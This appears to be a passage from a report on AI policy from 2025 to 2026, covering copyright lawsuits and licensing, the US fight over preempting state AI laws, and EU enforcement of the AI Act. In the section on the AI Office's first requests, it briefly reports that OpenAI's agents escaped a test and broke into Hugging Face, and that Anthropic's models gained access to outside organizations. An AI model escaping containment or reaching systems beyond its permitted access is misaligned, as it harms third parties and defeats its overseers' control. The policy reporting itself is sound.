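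Ross's history supports her argument. The lawsuit shut down Ross, a small company, years before any court found that it had done wrong. Thomson Reuters trained its own AI search on the same headnotes. A start-up in Anthropic's position would probably not have survived a $1.5 billion settlement. Meta's failed negotiations also suggest that licensing books is hard even for a company with $100 million to spend, because the rights are scattered among so many authors.

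Rightsholders can reply that Ross could have written its own questions from free court decisions, and that free training data does little for a start-up that cannot afford the computing power for a frontier model. Chhabria rejected their argument about lost fees, but he thought publishers would soon acquire the rights they needed to license books in bulk if developers had no free alternative. According to Hendrix, the Human Consent Foundation and Creative Artists Agency told Stein that such licenses are workable. The economist Joseph Stiglitz and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, joined briefs for the plaintiffs, so not everyone who worries about the power of large companies shares Craig's view.

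Which side is right depends partly on the kind of model. License fees are a small part of the cost of a frontier model, so they are unlikely to determine who can build one. They matter more to a company like Ross, which needed little computing power and whose main expense might well have been the data.

### Licensing deals and what reached creators

Many copyright owners have made deals without waiting for the courts. News Corp, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, agreed in 2024 to license its articles to OpenAI for a reported $250 million or more over five years. The New York Times licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025 while suing OpenAI. The film studio Lionsgate let Runway, which makes video generators, train a model on its film library. In late 2025 Universal Music settled its lawsuit against the music generator Udio, and Warner Music settled with both Udio and Suno. Each settlement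 included a license. Runway has since joined a brief supporting OpenAI's fair use defense, so paying for one license does not commit a developer to paying for all of them.

How much reaches the people who made the works varies greatly:

- **Books.** HarperCollins offered authors a deal, reportedly with Microsoft, that paid $5,000 per book for three years. Half went to the author, and authors could refuse.
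- **Academic publishing.** Informa, the owner of Taylor & Francis, expected more than $75 million from AI deals in 2024. Some of its authors complained that nobody had asked them.
- **News.** Le Monde agreed to give its journalists a quarter of its revenue from such licenses. French law entitles journalists to a share when platforms pay for news. American journalists on staff have no such right, because their employers usually own the articles.
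- **Music.** Universal and Warner said that artists would choose whether to take part, but the labels did not publish the amounts.

These examples support part of Craig's argument. Copyright produced payments, but creators got a substantial share mainly where they still owned their work or where a contract or another law guaranteed them one.

### Copyright as a brake on AI progress

Some people who fear catastrophic risk hope that copyright suits will slow the development of dangerous AI. They reason that having to find and pay copyright owners, or retrain without their works, will delay developers and give governments more time to write safety rules. The suits require no new law, and authors pursue them with their own lawyers.

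Meta's behavior is evidence against this theory. The authors sued Meta in July 2023, but the lawsuit did not stop it from downloading pirated books. According to the Northern District of California opinion, Meta downloaded another collection of them in early 2024, and it released Llama 3 that April.

Legal risk changed how Anthropic acquired books for training. Its staff grew wary of using pirated copies, and in 2024 the company began buying and scanning printed ones. This took money and time, but it gave Anthropic a large library that Alsup later ruled lawful. Developers also added filters and extra training to stop their models from repeating protected text. These measures make a model less likely to reproduce a novel, but they don't stop it from helping with a cyberattack.

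Developers can also train on synthetic data, which is text generated by other models. Microsoft reported that synthetic text made up about 40 percent of the training data for Phi-4, a small model it released in December 2024. Synthetic data only partly avoids copyright problems, because the models that generate it were usually trained on copyrighted works. But using synthetic data makes it harder for any one copyright owner to show what a developer took.

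A better test of the theory is how well a model performs when trained without unlicensed text. In 2025 researchers led by the nonprofit EleutherAI assembled eight terabytes of openly licensed and out-of-copyright text, called the Common Pile, and trained two small models on it. The models performed about as well as Meta's first two generations of Llama models of the same size, trained with similar computing power. This suggests that a total ban on unlicensed training would have delayed such models but not prevented them. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, which need far more text.

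Chhabria said the suggestion that copyright could halt AI "doesn't pass the straight face test." He thought developers might move "somewhat more slowly or make somewhat less money." He had a reason to play down the effect, since he was answering Meta's warning that a ruling for authors would stop the technology. But developers' behavior since then has been consistent with his view.

Two outcomes could have slowed a developer much more. A verdict near $72 billion might have bankrupted Anthropic, though its competitors would have continued. A court could order a developer to destroy a model, as the Times and Getty have asked. The Munich ruling comes closest to this, because removing the nine songs reliably would mean retraining the model, but the songs' rights holder could sell a license instead.

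Even if copyright slowed AI development, it would do so without regard to danger. Copyright protects novels and songs most strongly, but a model that helps someone make a weapon or attack a network would learn more from scientific papers and computer code. Academic publishers have already licensed many papers, and programmers share much of their code freely. Chhabria added that training on copyrighted books for nonprofit purposes "like national security or medical research" might be fair use even if it somewhat harmed the market. A military laboratory could therefore have a stronger defense than a company that sells a chatbot for writing romance novels.

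## Congress and the White House try to bar state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Federal judges decide whether developers owe authors for training data, but most American laws on digital replicas, chatbots and frontier models come from the states. In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Using federal power to override state law in this way is called preemption, and this proposal was unusually broad. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1 after a Tennessee senator objected on behalf of singers and children. The White House then tried an executive order, and in 2026 members of both parties drafted narrower bills.

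### The ten-year ban

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024. In spring 2025, the House of Representatives put a ten-year version into President Trump's budget bill. The moratorium would have stopped more than 1,000 bills pending in state legislatures, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025), and kept states from enforcing many of their existing AI laws.

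Technology trade groups, venture capitalists and several members of the administration supported the ban, arguing that companies could not compete with China while obeying 50 different sets of rules. Eric Lucero, a Republican legislator in Minnesota, answered that many other industries already did business under differing state rules. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that Congress can override a bad state law after it causes trouble, so it has no need to forbid all of them in advance.

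In the Senate, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz of Texas had to present the ban as a budget measure. Budget bills can pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need, but a Senate rule keeps unrelated policy out of them. Cruz therefore made federal broadband grants conditional on states not enforcing AI laws. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* reports that the Senate parliamentarian accepted this.

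The bill contained only $500 million for AI, but opponents warned that states could lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband program, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). The warning gave governors with little interest in AI a reason to oppose the ban, and 17 Republican governors asked Senate and House leaders to drop it.

### Tennessee's law on voices

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, feared the ban would block her state's ELVIS Act, the 2024 law against AI voice imitations. The text in AGORA's *ELVIS Act (Tennessee)* (2024) gives every individual "a property right" in the use of their name, photograph, voice or likeness. The right covers a simulated voice if listeners can readily identify whose voice it imitates.

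A singer can sue anyone who publishes her voice knowing she did not authorize it. She can also sue a company that distributes software whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. That would cover a program sold to imitate one star, but probably not a general-purpose chatbot. The act makes exceptions for news, criticism, satire and parody. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on the artist's behalf, so the labels had a direct interest in preserving the law.

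Cruz insisted in late June that his text did not affect the ELVIS Act. This question mattered to two other Republicans, according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won’t Impact Tennessee Copyright Law*. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina was waiting to see whether Cruz and Blackburn could settle it, and Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming said she would probably support the moratorium if Cruz was right.

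### The five-year compromise

On June 29, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a new version. It shortened the ban to five years and let states keep enforcing some laws, including those on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and people's names, voices and likenesses. But it protected these laws only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that same evening in *The AI Moratorium* that this clause would probably defeat the exemptions. The drafters had put it at the end of the list, after a comma, so a court would most likely apply it to every law listed. The ELVIS Act's burden falls almost entirely on AI companies, so it is disproportionate almost by definition.

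Tennessee could have pointed out that the act never mentions AI and that a human impersonator could break it too. But Arnold and Bullock thought any company facing enforcement could sue to block it, so the state would have had to win that argument in court, perhaps many times.

The clause could also have reached further than the original ban. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, warned that it would block even long-standing common law, the judge-made rules on matters such as fraud and negligence. Arnold and Bullock raised the same concern about state laws on data protection and face recognition.

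### Who opposed it

The compromise united its opponents within a day. On June 30 the Democrats on Cruz's committee collected their statements in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. Together with statements from the record labels' association, RIAA (2025), the privacy group EPIC (2025) and the governors, they show what each group said it was defending:

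| Group | Example | What it wanted to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Record labels | RIAA | Artists and rightsholders |
| Songwriters | Songwriters of North America | Remedies when AI exploits their work or likeness |
| Unions | International Longshore & Warehouse Union | State laws on automation |
| Child-safety groups | Common Sense Media | State protections against harm from social media and AI |
| Consumer groups | National Consumers League | Laws on automated decisions, as in telemarketing |
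| Privacy groups | EPIC | Laws against AI harms, including the ELVIS Act |
| State officials | 17 Republican governors | Consumers, and the states' freedom to legislate |
| AI safety groups | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Children's safety laws and the ELVIS Act |
| Conservative populists | Steve Bannon and Mike Davis | Children and "content creators" |

Americans for Responsible Innovation works on the dangers of advanced AI, but its statement on the moratorium was about children and Tennessee's singers. Bannon, a right-wing podcaster, and Davis, a conservative activist, made nearly the same argument. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which sides with OpenAI on fair use, also opposed the moratorium.

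Creators objected to the ban on public safety grounds as well as property grounds. In May the Human Artistry Campaign, an alliance of creators' organizations, had warned senators that the ban would "undermine public safety, creators' rights" and the ability of communities to protect themselves, according to The Trichordist's *@human_artistry Campaign Letter Opposing AI Safe Harbor Moratorium in Big Beautiful Bill* (2025). It cited deepfakes, discrimination and bias as examples.

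State attorneys general from both parties also opposed the moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* counts 40 of them, and Blackburn counted 37.

### The vote

Blackburn abandoned the compromise less than 24 hours after announcing it. She joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether. In the early hours of July 1, Blackburn listed the federal bills on privacy and digital replicas that Congress had failed to pass, and said the states had acted instead. Cruz himself then voted for the amendment. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it, which Mowshowitz attributes to his opposition to all amendments.

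The vote margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Neil Chilson, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, said Republican leaders already knew they had lost and wanted a unanimous vote to reunite the party before it passed the budget. He called the result "a really close win" for the moratorium's opponents.

The arithmetic supports him. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, and Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, counts Blackburn among four Republicans who had opposed the ban from the start. If all 47 members on the Democratic side joined those four, the amendment would get 51 votes. Without Blackburn it would get 50 and fail, because a tie defeats an amendment. Her vote was decisive on these numbers, though Davis claimed that night that more Republicans were ready to defect.

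Blackburn gave her reasons in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (2025), where she wrote that states were protecting "children, creators, and conservatives" from large technology companies. She named copyright infringement, imitation of people's voices, and sexual abuse material as harms, but did not mention weapons or loss of control.

Other factors strengthened her objection. Thierer thought that Republicans' hostility to large technology companies was "the differentiating factor," according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Many conservatives believed that social media companies had stifled their speech during the pandemic. Others cared about states' rights or the broadband money. Davis said he had also texted Trump, urging him to stay neutral despite pressure from officials who supported the ban, including Trump's AI adviser, David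 Sacks. Trump did not campaign hard for the ban, although Cruz said Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement."

Concern for singers and children therefore best explains Blackburn's break with Cruz and the attack on the exemptions. It explains the governors' position less well, because they also risked losing broadband grants. A senator with the same worries might have accepted the compromise if her party had trusted the technology companies more.

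### What the vote did for frontier safety laws

New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act a few weeks earlier, and California was still debating SB 53. Under the moratorium, either state could have adopted its frontier AI law, but enforcing it would have put federal money at risk. Both governors signed the bills within six months of the Senate vote.

The people who kept this possibility open had hardly mentioned catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz, whose greatest worry about AI is catastrophic risk, found that almost nobody in the fight raised it openly. The podcaster Joe Rogan was one exception, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene came close when she wrote that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. Mowshowitz presumed that such fears had influence in the background, which is possible but hard to check.

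He warned against drawing too broad a lesson. Opponents of a bad bill can object for different reasons because they all want it voted down, but supporters of a good bill have to agree on what it should do. He thought supporters should argue openly from the danger that worries them most. A reader of his post concluded instead that a safety bill should include provisions for other groups in order to build an equally wide coalition.

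### The executive order of December 2025

Republicans in Congress tried again to block state AI laws in November 2025, this time considering the annual defense bill as the vehicle (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG, 2025) announced that 36 attorneys general opposed the attempt. Their letter described scams, chatbots' "delusional" outputs and AI tools that engaged children inappropriately, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). This attempt failed too.

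Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11 he signed an order, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that gave federal agencies several tasks:

- The attorney general had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws, and the states that had them would lose certain broadband funds.
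- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state ones.
- Trump's advisers had to draft a law for Congress that would preempt state laws.

The recommended law could not preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centers or a state government's own use of AI. The order also called for national policy to respect copyright, but it did not exempt voice or consumer protection laws.

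Sacks promised that the administration would not oppose child-safety laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation*. But the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI … What Does it Mean?* pointed out that the written exemption covered only the recommendations to Congress, so the government could still sue a state over a child-safety law or withhold its funds.

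Frontier safety laws were more exposed to the order than the ELVIS Act was. The order told the Commerce Department to identify laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act consist largely of disclosure duties, while the ELVIS Act requires no disclosure.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the federal government has to win in court or make the state back down by withholding money. Six months later, House members still listed the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois among those that Congress would need to replace.

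### What the White House asked of Congress

The White House published the recommendations on March 20, 2026, in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Sacks summarized their themes as "5 Cs": child safety, communities, creators, censorship and competitiveness, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026). Child safety, creators and censorship closely match the concerns Blackburn had raised in defeating the moratorium. The framework had no separate heading for catastrophic risk, though the White House did recommend that national security agencies acquire the skills to understand frontier models.

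States could still enforce laws "of general applicability," including laws to protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. That clearly covers a general ban on child sexual abuse material, even when AI produces the material, but a statute written specifically for chatbots that talk to children might not count as general, a doubt similar to the one that defeated the 2025 compromise.

The framework offered creators a possible federal law on digital replicas and a way to negotiate licenses collectively without breaking antitrust law. It left fair use to the courts but stated the administration's belief that training on copyrighted material is lawful. It did not specify whether state voice laws such as the ELVIS Act would remain in force.

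State frontier safety laws clearly would not survive under the White House framework. It would bar states from regulating "AI development" on the grounds that it crosses state borders and affects national security. It would also bar them from penalizing developers for a third party's crimes, such as a cyberattack carried out with a company's model. The White House also opposed creating a new federal body to write rules for AI.

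### The bills of 2026

Blackburn had released her own draft, the Trump America AI Act, two days before the White House's recommendations. The law firm Alston & Bird found that it broadly followed the administration's priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability. According to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*, the draft preserved all generally applicable state laws, though some parts had their own preemption clauses. Blackburn had never opposed preemption in principle, but in 2025 she had asked Congress to protect children's safety, performers' likenesses and consumers' data first.

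In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would suspend state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use and deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

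The creators' own laws fall on both sides of this distinction. The ELVIS Act would probably survive because it mostly concerns publishing a voice or distributing a tool, but California's AB 2013, which requires developers to describe their training data, would not. Trahan's office said in an explanatory document that the bill would "federalize" the three states' frontier safety laws, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the new federal standards.

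Those standards would cover developers of the same size as SB 53 does but would be stricter in some respects. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per day instead of per violation. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would also require audits twice a year.

AI safety groups still opposed the bill. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the existing floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. For three years, no state could respond with stricter rules on development, even if models advanced faster than Congress expected. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it gave too little in exchange for what it took from the states, including on child safety and consumer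 protection.

On July 23 Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It covers risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports for the most advanced models, and would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

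The toughest proposal came from Cruz and two other senators, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In September 2026 they were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws and require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that the bill would also let the federal government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in court. The senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government would get. Cruz, who wrote the 2025 moratorium, was now considering a power over releases that California's governor had vetoed in SB 1047.

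Performers had a federal bill of their own, the NO FAKES Act, which Blackburn also supports. It would let people sue over unauthorized digital replicas and require online platforms to remove them quickly. The 2025 version kept existing state rights, including those in the ELVIS Act, according to The Trichordist's *@Human_Artistry Campaign Endorses NO FAKES Act to Protect Personhood from AI* (2025). The Recording Academy's *NO FAKES Act, Protecting Working Musicians Act Reintroduced* reports that supporters of an updated version include SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO as well as YouTube and OpenAI. OpenAI can support it without taking on much liability because the 2025 version made developers liable only for models designed specifically to create harmful replicas.

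By early December 2026 Congress had not enacted any of the proposals to preempt state AI laws:

| Proposal | Creators' laws | Children's laws | Consumer laws | Frontier safety laws | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, 2025 | Exempt on paper | Exempt on paper | General laws exempt on paper | Blocked for five years | Senate removed the moratorium |
| Executive order, 2025 | No exemption | Exempt only from the recommended law | No exemption | Open to challenge | Signed, but cannot repeal state laws |
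| White House framework, 2026 | Unclear for voice laws | General laws survive | General laws survive | Blocked | Recommendations to Congress |
| Trump America AI Act | General laws survive | General laws survive | General laws survive | Depends on individual clauses | Draft, March 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Voice laws probably survive; AB 2013 suspended | Survive if about use | Survive if about use | Federal standards replace them | Draft, June 2026 |
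| FRONTIER Act | Outside its main subject | Outside its main subject | Outside its main subject | National standards replace them | Introduced, July 2026 |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar bill | Not published | Not published | Not published | Overridden, with new federal powers | In negotiation, September 2026 |
| NO FAKES Act | Survive in the 2025 version | Outside its main subject | Outside its main subject | Outside its main subject | Reintroduced |

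Bills that Congress does not pass by January 3, 2027 will lapse when the new Congress begins, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Have the other groups left?

The exemptions create a danger for people who care mainly about catastrophic risk. In 2025 singers and parents opposed preemption because it threatened laws they supported. If Congress exempts those laws, their advocates may stop opposing preemption, and a small group of safety organizations would have to defend the frontier AI laws alone.

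SAG-AFTRA, which had lobbied for SB 1047, welcomed the White House framework in March 2026 and its recognition that American leadership in AI requires protection for human creativity, according to Fox News' *Hollywood union praises Trump's AI policy*. The union had reason to welcome it because a federal law on replicas would protect its members in every state. But the same framework would have barred states from enforcing frontier safety laws. The union's praise was not an endorsement of that provision, but it made the whole package easier to defend.

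Other allies kept opposing preemption. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation still opposed the executive order because it did not trust the exemption for children. Labor unions and consumer advocates attacked the Great American AI Act in June, and House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release, Tech Times reported. The draft bill mainly targeted state laws on AI development and left laws on AI use in place, yet groups outside AI safety were still willing to fight it.

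The coalition is therefore looser but still together, though Congress has not tested it with a vote since July 2025. The record labels and the largest children's groups, which did much to defeat the moratorium, were not prominent among the critics of the June draft. The draft suspended a training-data law many creators had wanted but probably spared the ELVIS Act.

Isolation would also harm safety groups less now than it would have in 2025. The original moratorium would have blocked state laws without replacing them, while the later congressional bills would replace state frontier safety laws with federal duties, some of them stricter. Whether a safety group should oppose such a bill depends on how much it trusts federal agencies to enforce those duties and how likely it thinks states are to pass anything stronger than SB 53.

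## Europe enforces the AI Act while Britain waits, 2025 to 2026

The European Commission began regulating frontier models while Congress argued over who should regulate them. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power under the AI Act to fine developers of general-purpose models and to order a model off the European market. In July 2024, the British government had promised a law on the most powerful models, but at the end of 2026 Britain still had none, and ministers had spent much of that time in a dispute with musicians and writers over copyright.

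### The Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers to have a copyright policy and to reduce systemic risks, but Articles 53 and 55 do not explain what a good policy or an adequate precaution looks like. Independent experts supplied the details in a Code of Practice, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025. Signing it is voluntary. A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. Other developers have to prove it another way and can expect more requests for information, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

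The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every developer of a general-purpose model, while the safety and security chapter applies only to the few whose models pose systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The transparency chapter is mainly a form for documenting a model. Under the copyright chapter, a developer promises not to get around paywalls when it collects web pages, to avoid known piracy sites, and to obey robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors may not copy from a website. The developer must also build in safeguards against reproducing protected works and give rightsholders an address for complaints.

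The safety and security chapter requires much more. A developer must assess four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also report to the AI Office on each model, protect the weights from theft and normally bring in outside evaluators, whom the final text of Article 55 had left out. It must send a first report within two to fifteen days of a serious incident, depending on the harm.

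### Lobbying on the drafts

The experts circulated three drafts before the final version. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reports that more than 1,000 people and organizations asked to take part and the Commission admitted nearly 400. Developers also had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. Everyone else had to submit questions beforehand and vote on which ones the chairs should answer. Campaign groups got a workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them to expect minor changes at most. Google, however, complained to the Commission that developers were heavily outnumbered.

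The copyright chapter met the most resistance. In a paper for the Swedish government, BusinessEurope called it the "make or break" chapter. Someone at an AI governance nonprofit told the campaigners that companies had also resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, "but it is nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright."

The first two drafts expected developers to check the copyright status of datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that this reversed the burden of proof by making developers show that they had complied, instead of making owners show that they had not. The third draft asked only for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information," and the final Code dropped the measure. But the final Code strengthened the measure on outputs, requiring technical safeguards against infringing copies where the third draft had asked for reasonable efforts.

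The third draft of the safety chapter made "large-scale, illegal discrimination" an optional risk, as Google and Microsoft had asked in identical wording. The risks that developers must always assess are now mostly catastrophic ones, which is some evidence for the complaint made in 2023 that concern about extinction was crowding out concern about bias. But the request came from technology companies, which wanted a shorter list.

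During the drafting of the Code, Nina George, honorary president of the European Writers' Council, said that without a list of every title used, authors could neither file complaints nor check whether developers respected their opt-outs. After the final version appeared, a coalition of European rightsholders' organizations called the Code and its accompanying documents a missed opportunity that mainly benefited developers.

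### Who signed

Twenty-one companies have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta are not on the Commission's list of signatories. Meta said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security. Shah reports in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* that the company called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach.

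The safety chapter, which calls for outside evaluators and data centers secured against spies, costs far more to follow than the copyright chapter, which calls for a copyright policy and a complaints address. xAI was therefore probably trying to avoid legal exposure rather than expense. Copyright owners could cite a written promise about training data in a lawsuit, whereas no comparable group is waiting to sue over a weak risk assessment. The company's later suit against California's AB 2013, which also concerns training data, fits this explanation.

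One company's decision is still weak evidence. Musk had publicly backed SB 1047, so he may care more about catastrophic risk than other executives. Refusing the copyright chapter also did not free xAI from the Act's copyright duties. OpenAI signed all three chapters while fighting a dozen copyright suits, which suggests that most developers could accept the copyright terms once the drafters had softened them. Meta rejected both the copyright and the safety duties, so its refusal does not show which it objected to more.

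### New powers and a small staff

According to Christoph, the AI Office can first demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code and help from independent experts. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding instead of continuing the case. A regulation that took effect on August 10 sets out how evaluations and fining proceedings work, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

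The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Because the Commission enforces these rules itself, a developer cannot escape a case by opening an office in another member state, as OpenAI in effect did with a case in Italy.

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers, including fines, for cases where talks fall short. Talks may get information faster than a legal demand would, but outsiders cannot judge what a developer conceded in them.

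The office has few people for this work. According to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of Parliament earlier in 2026 that it employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit's staff at 36. Three days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people. Even if all of them joined the safety unit, it would have fewer than half of the 160 staff that the think tank Pour Demain recommends for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

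### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal demands on August 24, 2026, under the heading "Simple request for information." More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received letters, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. A Commission spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

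The two subjects did not reach the same companies. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes copyright questions to more than 30 firms and separate security questions to selected developers of the most advanced models. The security questions covered:

- protection of models against theft, whether by people or by other AI systems
- the access that outside evaluators get, and what happens to their recommendations
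- monitoring of how people use a model after its release

Two incidents that summer made the security questions more urgent. OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models gained access to three outside organizations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. On October 9 the European Commission also convened its panel of independent scientists to discuss loss of control and whether models were becoming harder to monitor.

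By November the Commission was asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had since changed their precautions, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

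A case against either company might fail because the Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told reporters in October that the incidents therefore fall outside the Act. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could argue that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their internal research. The Commission would have a better argument if a model was already on sale in Europe when it escaped. Stan reports that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship.

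If the exemption covers the incidents, the AI Act has a gap where a loss of control is most likely to begin. California's much weaker SB 53 at least requires large developers to report on catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

### What copyright and safety duties have produced

The copyright duties have produced more public documents. In July 2025, the Commission issued a template for the training-data summaries. Developers have to list large public datasets and the top 10 percent of the internet domains they scraped, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). A novelist's small website will probably fall in the other 90 percent. The Commission recommends that developers answer questions about particular domains, but they do not have to.

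Several leading developers did not provide even this much at first, and in early 2026 they had published only broad descriptions of their data, although Hugging Face had completed the template in detail, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. Models that went on sale before August 2, 2025 also have a transition period until August 2027, so authors whose books were used to train older models may have to wait.

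The opt-out was also unfinished, because nobody had settled which machine-readable forms counted besides robots.txt. The Commission opened a consultation on this question, described in CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. It is also studying a central registry that would identify works by their digital fingerprints. Such a registry would help a photographer whose pictures appear on thousands of sites she does not control.

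In March 2026 the European Parliament declared that existing law, including the AI Act, was insufficient to handle licensing and infringement by generative AI. The Commission replied that it would review the 2019 copyright directive and consider new measures to get creators paid. So far the AI Act's copyright duties have given authors information but no money, whereas the $1.5 billion from Anthropic came from an American class action.

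The safety duties have given the public less information but the AI Office more. Since August 2025, developers have had to notify the Office of their most advanced models and discuss their risk assessments with it. After the incidents of 2026, it could demand an account of what went wrong. No European body could do that in 2023 when a model behaved dangerously. But much of the information the Office receives comes from the developers. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarizes, Pour Demain and two other groups asked for the means to verify developers' claims, such as those about how much computing power they use.

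By early December 2026, neither the copyright duties nor the safety duties had led to a fine or the withdrawal of a model. The safety duties were closer to a formal case. That probably had more to do with the summer's incidents than with the Commission's preferences, since it had asked far more companies about copyright than about security in its first letters.

### The rules that Europe postponed

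The AI Omnibus, the part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act, kept the original start date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. It postponed the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the rules on AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and these bans took effect on December 2, 2026.

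Authors and people worried about catastrophic risk therefore kept their parts of the Act on schedule, while workers must wait 16 months longer for theirs. The delayed rules include the employer's duty to inform staff before using a high-risk system, which was the little that unions had kept in the final text. They also include the requirement that some users of high-risk systems assess the effects on fundamental rights.

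As during the negotiations, the rules that affected the most businesses fared worst. The technical standards for high-risk systems were also not ready, which the Commission had given as a reason for the delay.

### Mistral's levy

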